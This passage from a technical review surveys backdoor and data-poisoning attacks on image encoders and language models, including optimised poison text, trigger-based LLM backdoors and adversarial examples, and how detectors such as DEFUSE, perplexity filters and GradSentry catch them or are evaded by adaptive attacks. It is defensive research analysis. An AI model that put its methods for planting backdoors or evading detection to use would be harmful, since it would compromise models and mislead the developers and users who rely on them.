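| SSL Backdoor | images | 51% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| BLTO | images | 87% | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| CLIP Backdoor | images and captions | 95% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The local-outlier detector was no better than guessing on either attack against an image-only encoder, probably because these attacks link the trigger to the target differently from attacks on CLIP. In CLIP, the attacker gives unrelated pictures a caption naming the target, and the pictures' features end up far from everything else. In an image-only encoder, the attacker adds the trigger to genuine target-class images, and the features of triggered inputs end up among those of the target class.

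The optimisation doesn't seem to be why the detector fails, since the fixed patch evaded it equally well. DECREE and DEFUSE did better on BLTO than on the fixed patch. BLTO's backdoor works more reliably, which probably makes it easier to detect.

### Comparing the features with the picture

In DEFUSE, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator to draw a picture from the suspect encoder's features alone, then used a separate, trusted encoder to compare the drawing with the original. For a clean image of a dog, the generator draws a dog. Adding BLTO's trigger gives the image the features of the target class, so the drawing shows something else.

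At the reported threshold, DEFUSE caught 87% of BLTO's triggered images, and 81% of the images it flagged were triggered. If half the images tested were clean, its false positive rate was about 20%. At that rate, if only one image in a hundred were triggered, about 4% of the flagged images would be triggered.

DEFUSE may also be better at catching triggered inputs than poisoned training images. A poisoned image of a truck still shows a truck, so the drawing would match. Chen and colleagues ran a harder test in which 1% of the data were poisoned and a detector could remove at most 10%. DEFUSE found 44% of the SSL Backdoor images, and the attack still succeeded 49% of the time after retraining. Adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean images raised the share found to 99.8% and nearly eliminated the attack. The test did not include BLTO.

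DEFUSE was also tested against an adaptive attack that added noise to triggered images to make the drawing match the original. The probability that DEFUSE ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one fell to 0.78. Adding random noise to the incoming images brought it back to 0.90.

A related method, *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), compares the suspect encoder's features directly with those from trusted encoders. Encoders trained separately on large datasets tend to represent the same pairs of images as similar, so the defender can train a scoring network, without poisoned examples, to recognise when two sets of features come from the same image. A second network uses the trusted features to repair the suspect ones. Across seven attacks on image-only encoders, including BLTO, the repair cut the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% without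 reducing accuracy on clean images.

These comparisons are hard to evade because the attack works only if the victim's encoder represents an image without a truck as if it contained one, and an encoder without the backdoor usually won't. BLTO's attacker controls some of the victim's data but not the trusted encoders. An attacker who controls the whole training process has more options, including backdoors that are provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions. Those proofs cover inspection of the model, but may not cover this kind of comparison.

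The defence depends on those other encoders being clean. Chen and colleagues tested it with four of them, assuming that the attacker had also planted the backdoor in some. The attack still failed completely in three of the four cases when one encoder was compromised, but it succeeded every time when all four were.

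## Optimised poison in the training text of language models

People who publish text may want to know whether a company has trained a language model on it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find out that is itself a form of data poisoning. Before publishing a collection of text, the owner mixes in a small amount of optimised text. A model trained on the collection learns to answer a secret prompt with a secret reply, and the owner later checks for that reply. Bouaziz and colleagues planted only harmless replies, but they acknowledge that someone could use the method to plant harmful behaviour. The secret prompt would then be the trigger of a backdoor.

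### A reply that never appears in the training data

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters on billions of tokens so that the tokens that actually come next get high probabilities. The simplest way to teach a model a secret reply to a prompt is to put both in its training text. This planted sequence is called a canary. Canaries work very well, but a company can stop its model from repeating training text word for word, and whoever planted the canary would then not see the reply.

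Bouaziz and colleagues therefore teach the reply indirectly, using the gradient matching that made a network mistake a bird for a dog. Let $s$ be the secret prompt, $r$ the secret reply, and $p_w$ the probabilities given by a surrogate model with parameters $w$. The owner looks for a text $z$ that would change the model in the same direction as training on the secret itself:

$$\max_z \; \cos\big(\nabla_w \log p_w(r \mid s),\; \nabla_w \log p_w(z)\big).$$

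With images, the attacker could follow the gradient by making pixels slightly lighter or darker, but there is no token a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". However, a language model first turns each token into a vector, and vectors can be averaged. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore let each position in $z$ hold a mixture of tokens, say 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", and feed the model the weighted average of their vectors. The weights vary continuously, so they can be adjusted by following the gradient. The owner then draws one real token for each position. This may make the match worse, because the model will train on the drawn tokens, not the mixtures.

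The secret never appears in the training data as a sequence, but its words can appear separately. The sample poison printed in the paper repeats "fulfil" five times and "Walter" three times, and both words are in the corresponding secret. To test whether such overlaps explain the result, Bouaziz and colleagues made random texts that each paired one token of the prompt with one token of the reply. These had a much weaker effect, so the model seems to learn more from the gradient-matched poison than which words go together.

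### The binomial test

The owner draws the reply at random from the whole vocabulary, which has $V = 49{,}136$ tokens. To test a model, the owner gives it the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the reply is among the model's $\ell$ most likely next tokens. A model that never trained on the collection has no information about the reply. Its $\ell$ guesses therefore include the right token with probability $\ell/V$, however good or bad the model is. If the owner tests $n$ tokens and finds $T$ of them, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is

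$$p = \sum_{j=T}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{j} \left(1-\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{n-j}.$$

With $\ell = 20$ and four tokens, an innocent model gets at least one token right 0.16% of the time and all four about three times in $10^{14}$. This p-value is the exact false positive rate of the owner's test, meaning the share of innocent models it would wrongly flag. This holds only if the owner drew the secret before seeing the model, so in a dispute the owner would want a dated record of the secret.

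The test needs only the model's top few predictions, which some commercial services reveal. Older ways of checking whether a model was trained on a text need all of the model's probabilities.

### What the experiments found

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In the main design, they made 64 poison texts of 256 tokens for each secret. They scattered copies of these texts through the training data, then trained new models from scratch, with different starting parameters, on 5 or 10 billion tokens. Less than 0.005% of the tokens were poison.

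On the largest model, four secrets with five-token replies gave a p-value of about $10^{-55}$. The formula gives this value if 17 of the 20 tokens are among the top 19 predictions. A canary test based on the model's loss gave $4 \times 10^{-15}$, which is already far beyond reasonable doubt. The new test's main practical advantage is therefore that it needs little access to the model.

Poison made on one model also worked on others. The table shows the results for a victim model with 135 million parameters, four one-token replies and $\ell = 10$. The last column was calculated with the binomial formula.

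| Surrogate model | p-value | Reply tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | $8 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1 of 4 |
| 360 million | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2 of 4 |
| 1.4 billion | $3 \times 10^{-11}$ | 3 of 4 |

Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that larger surrogates make better poison. They may be right, but each step in the table is a difference of only one token. All the models also used the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and nobody knows whether the poison would work on a model with a different one.

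The poisoned models otherwise looked normal. They gave the secret reply to the secret prompt and not to ordinary questions, random characters or random tokens. Their scores on six benchmarks ranged from slightly above those of clean models to 2.4 percentage points below. One of the six, the multiple-choice test MMLU, could hardly have shown a loss, because the clean models scored about 24%, close to chance.

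### Two filters that catch the text

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish between "model stealthiness", which is how well a poisoned model avoids detection, and "input stealthiness", which is how well the poisoned data avoid it. In *Winter Soldier*, the models looked normal but the poison text was incoherent, with passages such as "famous of Climate article discusses, fulfil to a better the way".

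Bouaziz and colleagues ran a quality classifier from the chip maker NVIDIA on their poison, and it rated every text as low quality. A quality classifier is a model that scores documents so that developers can discard the worst before training. According to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developers usually train these classifiers on stand-ins for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. Developers use the classifiers to get better models, whether or not they suspect an attack.

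They also propose a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\log \text{perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text, so a defender can discard everything above a threshold. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets the threshold at the lowest value that keeps all the clean examples.

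The evidence for this second filter is weaker. Bouaziz and colleagues report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison but none for clean text, so there is no baseline. The figure is also suspiciously low, since it would mean that each token of the word salad was about as predictable to the model as a choice among nine tokens. It may be the logarithm of the perplexity, in which case the perplexity would be about 5,400 and the filter would easily catch the poison. They also don't report how much clean text either filter would remove.

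Other work does support using perplexity to detect text optimised with gradients. In tests of documents planted for a language model to look up, *MIRAGE* (2025) found a median log-perplexity near 5 for text from a gradient-based method and near 1 for ordinary documents.

But averaging over a whole document can hide a short passage. If 20 tokens with a log-perplexity of 8.6 sit in a 1,000-token document that otherwise averages 2.5, the average rises only to 2.6. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested filters on emails, therefore also measured perplexity in short windows, and windows of 20 tokens worked best. The paper warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so a strict filter may remove them along with the poison.

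Both filters flag strange language, which poison written in plain sentences doesn't contain. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) measured an average perplexity of 7.8 for its fluent poisoned responses, compared with 14.1 for benign ones. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would have removed more clean data than poison. Graf and colleagues ran a simulation with the filters used for Dolma 3, a public training dataset. Of the extracted pages containing natural-sounding poison, 5.5% survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments in the same places. The filters reduced the amount of poison, but they did so by removing most pages of both kinds.

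### Why small changes are harder to hide in text

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker may change each by up to 8 in either direction, there are 17 options per value and about $10^{3780}$ versions of the image, nearly all of which look the same to a person. The attacker can change thousands of values slightly, and the small effects add up to a large change in the gradient.

The smallest possible change to a text is replacing a whole token. A reader may notice a single wrong word, and even a replacement that fits the sentence usually changes its meaning. The 49,136-token vocabulary in *Winter Soldier* allows about $10^{1200}$ texts of 256 tokens, but almost all are nonsense. If about ten tokens are plausible at each position, some $10^{256}$ fluent texts remain. That is enough that at least one may well have a suitable gradient, but the attacker has only about ten tokens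 to choose from at each step.

The constraint is also harder to write down for text than for images, where the attacker can cut back any change that exceeds the limit. Fluency has no such simple rule, and a mixture of tokens has no meaning for a reader to judge. An attacker could add a penalty for high perplexity to the objective, but Bouaziz and colleagues imposed no such constraint. Their results show that unconstrained gradient matching produces conspicuous text, but not how much of the effect would survive if the text had to be readable. The researchers expect that further work could make the poison stealthier.

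### Plain poison, without the optimisation

An attacker who doesn't mind the target behaviour appearing in the training data does not need gradient matching. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger.

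Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered instead. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed also changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

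The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. For the largest model in *Winter Soldier*, the limit of 0.005% comes to 500,000 tokens. The goals differ too much for a close comparison, but optimisation doesn't seem to have made the poison much more compact. It did keep the reply out of the data.

Souly and colleagues did not test any data filters, and a perplexity filter should easily find their gibberish. Rewriting the training text with another model may also help. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish-style poison, though about two-thirds of the false claims in more natural poison survived. Further training on clean text also weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the instruction and safety training that companies normally apply after pre-training.

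If the number of poisoned documents stays constant while datasets grow, even a good filter will flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 10,000 clean documents for each poisoned one.

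The choice of poisoned examples matters as well as their number. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on a fixed number of poisoned examples, and found that the backdoor's success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which plain examples carried it. Scores based on each example's gradient predicted poorly which sets would work, because the examples affect one another during training. A developer who tests a model with randomly chosen poison may therefore underestimate the danger. Draganov and colleagues (2026), whose poison survived eleven data-level defences, found that success depended on the poison's share of the data and not on the number of examples.

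### Looking at the gradient of each example

If fluent poison reads like ordinary text, a defender can look instead at how each example would change the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, do this for fine-tuning data. For each example, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. This gradient is a matrix. A standard decomposition splits it into separate directions and gives the strength of each, called a singular value. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$, and measures how evenly the strength is spread:

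$$q_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_i \sigma_i}, \qquad \bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16} \sum_{j=1}^{16} q_j \log q_j.$$

The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example's gradient is concentrated in a few directions because the example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned example's gradient is more spread out because the example must also link a trigger to a new response. GradSentry looks for a gap between low and high scores in the dataset and removes every example above the gap. It can score each example alone, so unlike detectors that sort examples into clusters, it doesn't need the poisoned examples to form a group.

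They tested it on Llama-2-7B with four question-and-answer datasets, a 10% poisoning rate and four kinds of trigger, including one that rewrites the whole question in the style of the Bible. The precision figures in the table are derived from the paper's recall and F1 scores.

| Data | Poison found | Flagged examples that were poison | Clean examples flagged when there was no poison |
|---|---|---|---|
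| WebQA | 100% | 54–58% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | over 99% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 100% | over 99% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 100% | 95% | 0.6% |

The backdoor never worked after filtering. GradSentry also found all the poison when its share ranged from 1% to 90%. GraCeFul, an older gradient detector, missed about 11% of the poison on WebQA, though it flagged almost no clean examples there. When WebQA contained no poison, it flagged nearly half of the data.

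These results are very good, but GradSentry may partly be detecting answer length. In every attack, the poisoned answer was a normal answer followed by an invitation to click on a link. The last-layer gradient is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one direction. If the loss is computed only on the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, the gradient for an answer of $T$ tokens has at most $T$ non-zero singular values, so its score can't exceed $\log T / \log 16$. For eight tokens, this limit is 0.75, which is about the best threshold on three of the four datasets. Short clean answers would fall below the threshold whatever they contained, while the added invitation would make poisoned answers long enough to exceed it. A backdoor that replaced one short answer with another would be a good test, and GradSentry could not catch it at the same threshold.

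Zhao and colleagues did test an adaptive attack, which added ordinary sentences to the question and mixed part of the correct answer into the poisoned one. GradSentry still found everything. But the invitation to click stayed in place, so the attack didn't shorten the answers. They describe a stronger attack that they did not run, in which the attacker minimises the detector's score while keeping the backdoor effective:

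$$\min_P \sum_{i \in P} \bar{H}_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{success}(w^*(P)) \ge c, \quad w^*(P) \in \arg\min_w L(D \cup P,\, w).$$

This is again a bi-level problem, with concealment as the outer objective. It would be hard to solve, since the text is discrete and the attacker would have to differentiate through the gradients and their decomposition. Zhao and colleagues limit their robustness claim to the attack they tested. They also leave pre-training to later work, so we can't tell from GradSentry's results whether it would find the poison in *Winter Soldier*.

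### Working back from the behaviour

Other gradient methods trace a model's behaviour back to the training examples that produced it. An influence score estimates how much a training example affects a chosen output, often using the inverse Hessian that appears in the hypergradient. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) ranked training examples for text-summarising models by such a score. With 10% of the data poisoned, the top fifth of the ranking contained between 75% and 88% of the poison, depending on the attack. More than half of that top fifth was therefore clean, so the method needs a further check of the model's behaviour to separate the clean examples from the poisoned ones.

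Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made this kind of comparison practical for large datasets by dropping the Hessian and using only the last four blocks of the network. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They tested the method on two models that had begun to give harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs. An insecure program matched the harmful answers better than a secure one 86.5% of the time for one model, but only 60.4% of the time for the other. Chance would give 50%.

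They then removed the 20% of the large dataset that best matched a set of unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick into complying with harmful requests. Attack success fell by up to 22%, and the models largely kept their abilities. Nobody had deliberately poisoned this dataset, and removing about 188,000 examples is an imprecise remedy, but the result suggests that gradients can help find examples that look harmless but have harmful effects.

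The method needs examples of the unwanted behaviour to compare against. A developer who knew the secret prompt and reply in *Winter Soldier* could rank the training texts by how closely their gradients matched the secret's, which is the quantity the owner had maximised. But the prompt is 256 random tokens long, so the developer would be very unlikely to guess it.

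## Altered inputs to a model that is already trained

The attackers in the earlier sections all interfered with training. An attacker can also alter an input to a model that is already trained, which produces an adversarial example. The basic form of this attack has only one level of optimisation, because the attacker can't change the model's parameters. So if adversarial examples are also hard to detect, nesting can't be the only reason attacks are hard to detect.

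Let $w$ be the trained parameters, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. The attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most harm:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \ell(w;\, x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every colour value } j.$$

In the poisoning formula, $w^*$ depended on the attacker's data, so the attacker needed a hypergradient. Here $w$ is fixed, so the attacker can use an ordinary gradient with respect to the image, which is exact. The attacker moves the colour values a small step along this gradient, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

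The mirror problem fixes the error and minimises the change:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{the model puts } x+\delta \text{ in a wrong class } t.$$

A linear classifier shows how the two are related. Suppose the score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ is positive for the correct class. If each value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the most harmful change moves every value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$. The smallest limit that allows an error is $f(x)/\sum_j |w_j|$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. If every weight has size 0.01, a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker lower the score by 0.96. Moving each value by the same amount, but up or down at random, would typically change the score by only 0.017. An image with a score of 0.5 would almost certainly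 still be classified correctly after the random change, but the attacker could cause an error with a limit just over 4/255.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered inputs correctly. The attack becomes the inner problem and the developer's choice of parameters the outer one:

$$\min_w \sum_i \ell(w;\, x_i + \delta_i^*(w),\, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_i^*(w) \in \arg\max_{|\delta| \le \varepsilon} \ell(w;\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i).$$

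The developer is now Stackelberg's leader and the attacker is the follower. One would expect the developer to need a hypergradient, since the worst perturbation $\delta^*$ shifts when $w$ does. For one image, the full derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} + \left(\frac{d\delta^*}{dw}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta\, \ell.$$

But the attacker maximises the same loss that the developer minimises, and this removes the second term. If the change to a colour value is strictly inside the limit, the loss has no slope in that direction, or the attacker would have changed the value further. If the change is at the limit, it normally stays there when $w$ moves slightly. For each value, then, either the slope or the movement is zero. The developer can therefore find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step.

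For the linear classifier, adversarial training is equivalent to reducing every correct score by $\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$ during training, which discourages large weights much as regularisation does. In a deep network, the developer can only approximate the worst perturbation, and a model trained against a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one.

The shortcut also requires the developer to know what the attack is maximising. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) covers the case where the developer doesn't know this and sees only the altered inputs that an outside program returns. Its method estimates $d\delta^*/dw$ by changing one model parameter at a time and measuring how the returned inputs change. In its basic form, the method runs the attack once per parameter at every training step, so a network with a million parameters needs a million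 runs per step.

### Attacks prepared on one model and used on another

The one-level attack assumes that the attacker has the victim's parameters. Without them, the attacker can prepare the change on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, but a change that exploits the quirks of one network often fails on another.

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, add an outer level that chooses where the search starts. Gradient attacks usually begin at the original image or a random point near it. Here the attacker learns a starting change $s$ by checking the result on a second surrogate. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the losses of the two surrogates and $v$ the parameters of the first, the problem is

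$$\max_s\; \ell_2\big(x + \delta^*(s)\big), \quad \text{where a few steps from } s \text{ on} \quad \max_\delta \min_v \big[\ell_1(v;\, x+\delta) + \tau\, \ell_1(v;\, x)\big] \quad \text{lead to } \delta^*(s).$$

In the inner problem, the first surrogate adapts during the attack to resist the change, and the term with weight $\tau$ keeps it accurate on the original image. A change that still works despite this adaptation is less likely to depend on that surrogate's peculiarities. Once the attacker has a good starting point, an ordinary ten-step attack produces the final change.

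To improve $s$, Liu and colleagues compute the hypergradient from the implicit formula, using conjugate gradients and adding a small term to the Hessian for stability. The formula assumes an exact optimum, but an isolated exact optimum would not move if the attacker shifted the starting point slightly. The calculation is therefore better seen as a heuristic that has to be justified by experiments.

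The paper tests attacks prepared on ResNet-50, with Inception-v3 as the second surrogate, against ten other networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives average success rates for a plain gradient attack and a stronger one that uses momentum, calculated from the paper's results for each victim network.

| Victims | Plain | Plain, learned start | Momentum | Momentum, learned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
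| 4 convolutional networks | 20.1% | 28.0% | 41.2% | 51.3% |
| 3 robust ensembles | 8.4% | 11.6% | 19.3% | 27.6% |
| 3 transformers | 9.4% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 25.2% |

Liu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 23% across 24 combinations of their method with existing attacks. Over all ten victims, their method raised the plain attack's success rate from 13.4% to 18.4%. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement, because running the plain attack for 40 steps instead of ten left its success rate almost unchanged.

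The second surrogate gave the attacker information that the plain attack lacked, so Liu and colleagues also tried replacing it with randomly varied copies of the first surrogate. The average success rate rose slightly, to 18.9%. Nearly half of the improvement over the plain attack came from one victim model, MobileNet, where success rose from 37% to 63%. On one of the transformers, success hardly changed.

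The gains were larger in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene. The usual score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Eight convolutional victims averaged about 78% on clean images. With a transformer as the surrogate, the best competing attacks lowered this to about 23%, and the two-level attack lowered it to 12%. Against another transformer, Setr, the two-level attack lowered the score to 37.5% and its best competitor to 39%. The second surrogate in this test was a convolutional network, which probably helped against the convolutional victims.

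The nesting in this attack makes the change $\delta$ work on more models, but it does not help hide the change. The limit on the size of $\delta$ is the same as in the one-level attack.

### A victim that solves its problem again

Clustering sorts data into groups without using labels. It has no already trained model to apply to new inputs, so when the attacker alters the data, the victim must cluster the altered data from scratch. The altered inputs are also the training data, so the attack has two levels for the same reason that poisoning does.

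Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, work this out for convex clustering. The method gives each data point $x_i$ a representative $z_i$ by solving

$$\min_{z}\; \tfrac12 \sum_i \lVert z_i - x_i \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_{i<j} c_{ij} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert.$$

The first sum keeps each representative near its point, and the second, with weights $c_{ij}$, pulls the representatives together until some coincide. Points with the same representative form a cluster. The solution is unique, which avoids the ambiguity that affects neural networks.

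The attacker adds a perturbation $e$ to the data. In one version of the attack, they maximise a score $U(e)$ for how much the clusters change, subject to $\lVert e \rVert \le a$. In the other, they look for the smallest $e$ that reaches a chosen score. The one-level attack can be stated in the same two ways, but here each version contains a second optimisation problem.

Small perturbations often leave the clusters unchanged. In one of Zheng and Li's examples, points at 0, 2, 10 and 14 form two pairs. With a suitable $\gamma$, the third point can move from 10 to anywhere between 8.8 and about 22.7 without changing the clusters. Moving it to −4 puts it in a cluster with 0 and 2. As the perturbation grows, the score therefore stays flat and then jumps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker could not use a hypergradient to choose a direction.

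The score is twice the number of pairs of points that used to share a cluster and no longer do, or the reverse. If $s$ of $n$ points move from one of two clusters to the other, it equals $2s(n-s)$. With five points, the score is therefore 12 whether two or three of them move.

In the main experiment, Zheng and Li took one measurement from each of 100 flowers in the Iris dataset and shifted five of the values by the same amount. Shifts between −1.15 and 4.30 did not change the clusters. At 4.30, six flowers changed cluster and the score jumped to $2 \times 6 \times 94 = 1{,}128$. The attacker needed a shift of −5.65 to reach a target score of 1,200.

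They also compared two ways of searching for the best shift, on Iris and two other small datasets, Seeds and Wine. Trying every value on a fine grid took 13 to 16 seconds. A general-purpose optimiser that follows estimated slopes was three to six times faster but found a lower score on all three datasets, as expected with such a jagged objective. On Seeds, the grid search found a shift with a higher score, but it changed the labels of only 25 points, while the optimiser's shift changed 75. So an attacker who wanted to relabel as many points as possible would need a different score.

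The limit $a$ is the only part of the attack meant to conceal it. Zheng and Li justify the limit by arguing that a larger perturbation would be easy to detect, and they kept the shifts within about 30% of the measurement's range. They did not run a detector, and shifting five values out of 100 by that much might well show up in a simple plot.

### Ten detectors and what they looked for

Early defences tried to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly. This proved so difficult that many researchers tried to detect and reject the examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

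They considered three attackers. The first doesn't know there is a detector and looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The second knows the detector completely and extends the objective so that the change must fool both the classifier and the detector. The third knows the kind of detector but not its parameters, so it must develop its attack on a surrogate detector. The table groups the detectors by the property each relied on.

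| What the detector relied on | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained to recognise adversarial images (two detectors) | MNIST: about 98% caught. CIFAR-10: 70% caught, 40% false positives | Always evaded; changes about 10% larger on MNIST |
| A network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% caught, 28% false positives | Evaded; changes about a third larger |
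| Activity in directions where clean pixels hardly vary | Worked on MNIST, useless on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Discarding those directions before classifying | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary unprotected network |
| Directions of variation in the inner layers | MNIST: 62% caught, 37% false positives. CIFAR-10: 56% and 40% | Had already failed |
| A statistical test comparing two sets of images | Missed the attack, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Had already failed |
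| How typical the last hidden layer's features are | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded; changes almost twice as large on MNIST |
| Whether predictions stay stable when parts of the network switch off at random | MNIST: 75% caught. CIFAR-10: 95% caught | Evaded 98% of the time; changes almost twice as large on MNIST, several times larger on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image | MNIST: 80% of attacks stopped working | Evaded with no larger changes |

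Some of the detectors scored much better in their original tests because the attacks in those tests were weak. The detector that reads the inner layers caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the clean images.

Other detectors relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. Its digits sit in the middle of the image, so the border pixels are nearly always black. Standard attacks change those pixels slightly, which produces variation in directions where clean digits have almost none. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference of this kind. An attacker can also avoid the problem on MNIST by leaving the border unchanged.

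The test for typical features failed on CIFAR-10 because it scored the adversarial image as more typical than the original photograph in 80% of cases.

Of the ten detectors, the one that used randomness forced the attacker to make the largest changes. It switches off parts of the network at random, so the attacker needs a change that fools many versions of the network at once, which is about as hard as fooling an unseen model. These changes were almost visible on MNIST, but a person still couldn't see them on CIFAR-10.

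Keeping the detector's parameters secret made little difference. For one of the trained networks, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half the training data and the defender the other half. Attacks prepared on the attacker's own copy succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended model in the same way. Against the test of typical features, an attacker with 5% of the data did as well as one with the detector itself. Keeping SAGE's feature network secret may not protect it much either.

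Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property separated adversarial examples from ordinary images. A later proof links detecting adversarial examples to classifying them correctly, which suggests that detection was never likely to be an easy alternative.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

By 2020, researchers who proposed a defence nearly always tested it against an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether those tests were good enough for thirteen defences from leading conferences. They got past all thirteen, usually with attacks simpler than those in the original papers.

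Five of the defences had a detection step. One compared a classifier's scores with and without random noise added to the image, on the theory that adversarial examples are more fragile than clean ones. The original paper reported that it caught 71% of attacks on CIFAR-10. After Tramèr and colleagues extended the attacker's objective to cover the defence, it caught none, though it still wrongly flagged some clean images. A related detector also checked how many steps an attack would need to change the prediction, and Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial examples that passed both checks.

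Another defence rejected images that received an unusual set of class probabilities. When an attack targeted only the classifier, this check caught only 20% of attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. An attack that also took the check into account always succeeded on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it succeeded 90% of the time, but the defence was so random that it also misclassified between 5% and 10% of unaltered digits.

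A detector for speech recognition compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript. Attackers could fool both the recogniser and the detector every time. Doing so raised the typical change to the sound wave from 41 to 46 units on a scale of 65,536.

The defence that held up best used adversarial training and had a separate detector for each class, which learned to reject perturbed images of other classes. Accuracy on attacked images fell from 30% to 11% in one version, at a false positive rate of 5%, and from 55% to 37% in the other. Further attempts to break the defence barely lowered either figure, so it had some effect, but even the better version did worse than ordinary adversarial training with no detector.

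Tramèr and colleagues also explain that standard attacks are easy to detect because each way of stating the problem leaves its own sign. An attacker who minimises the change stops as soon as the prediction flips, so the image ends up unusually close to the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can flip the prediction back. An attacker who maximises the loss changes the image as much as the limit allows, which leaves the model unusually confident in the wrong answer. A detector can learn to recognise either sign, but an image can fool the model without showing one, and an attacker who knows about the detector can aim for an ordinary level of confidence.

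A failed adaptive attack proved to be weak evidence that a defence is safe. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested combined several networks trained to disagree in their less likely answers. The paper that introduced it reported 48% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Tripling the attack's step size cut this to 26%, running the attack for 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeated attempts with a second method cut it to zero. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed by hand for each defence.

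Many detectors of poisoned data have never faced an adaptive attack. An attacker with access to a trained model can include the detector in the objective and follow an ordinary gradient. A poisoner must also predict how the victim's training will respond to each change in the data. This nested problem makes adaptive attacks on poisoning detectors harder to run, so the lack of successful ones may reflect this difficulty more than the strength of the detectors.

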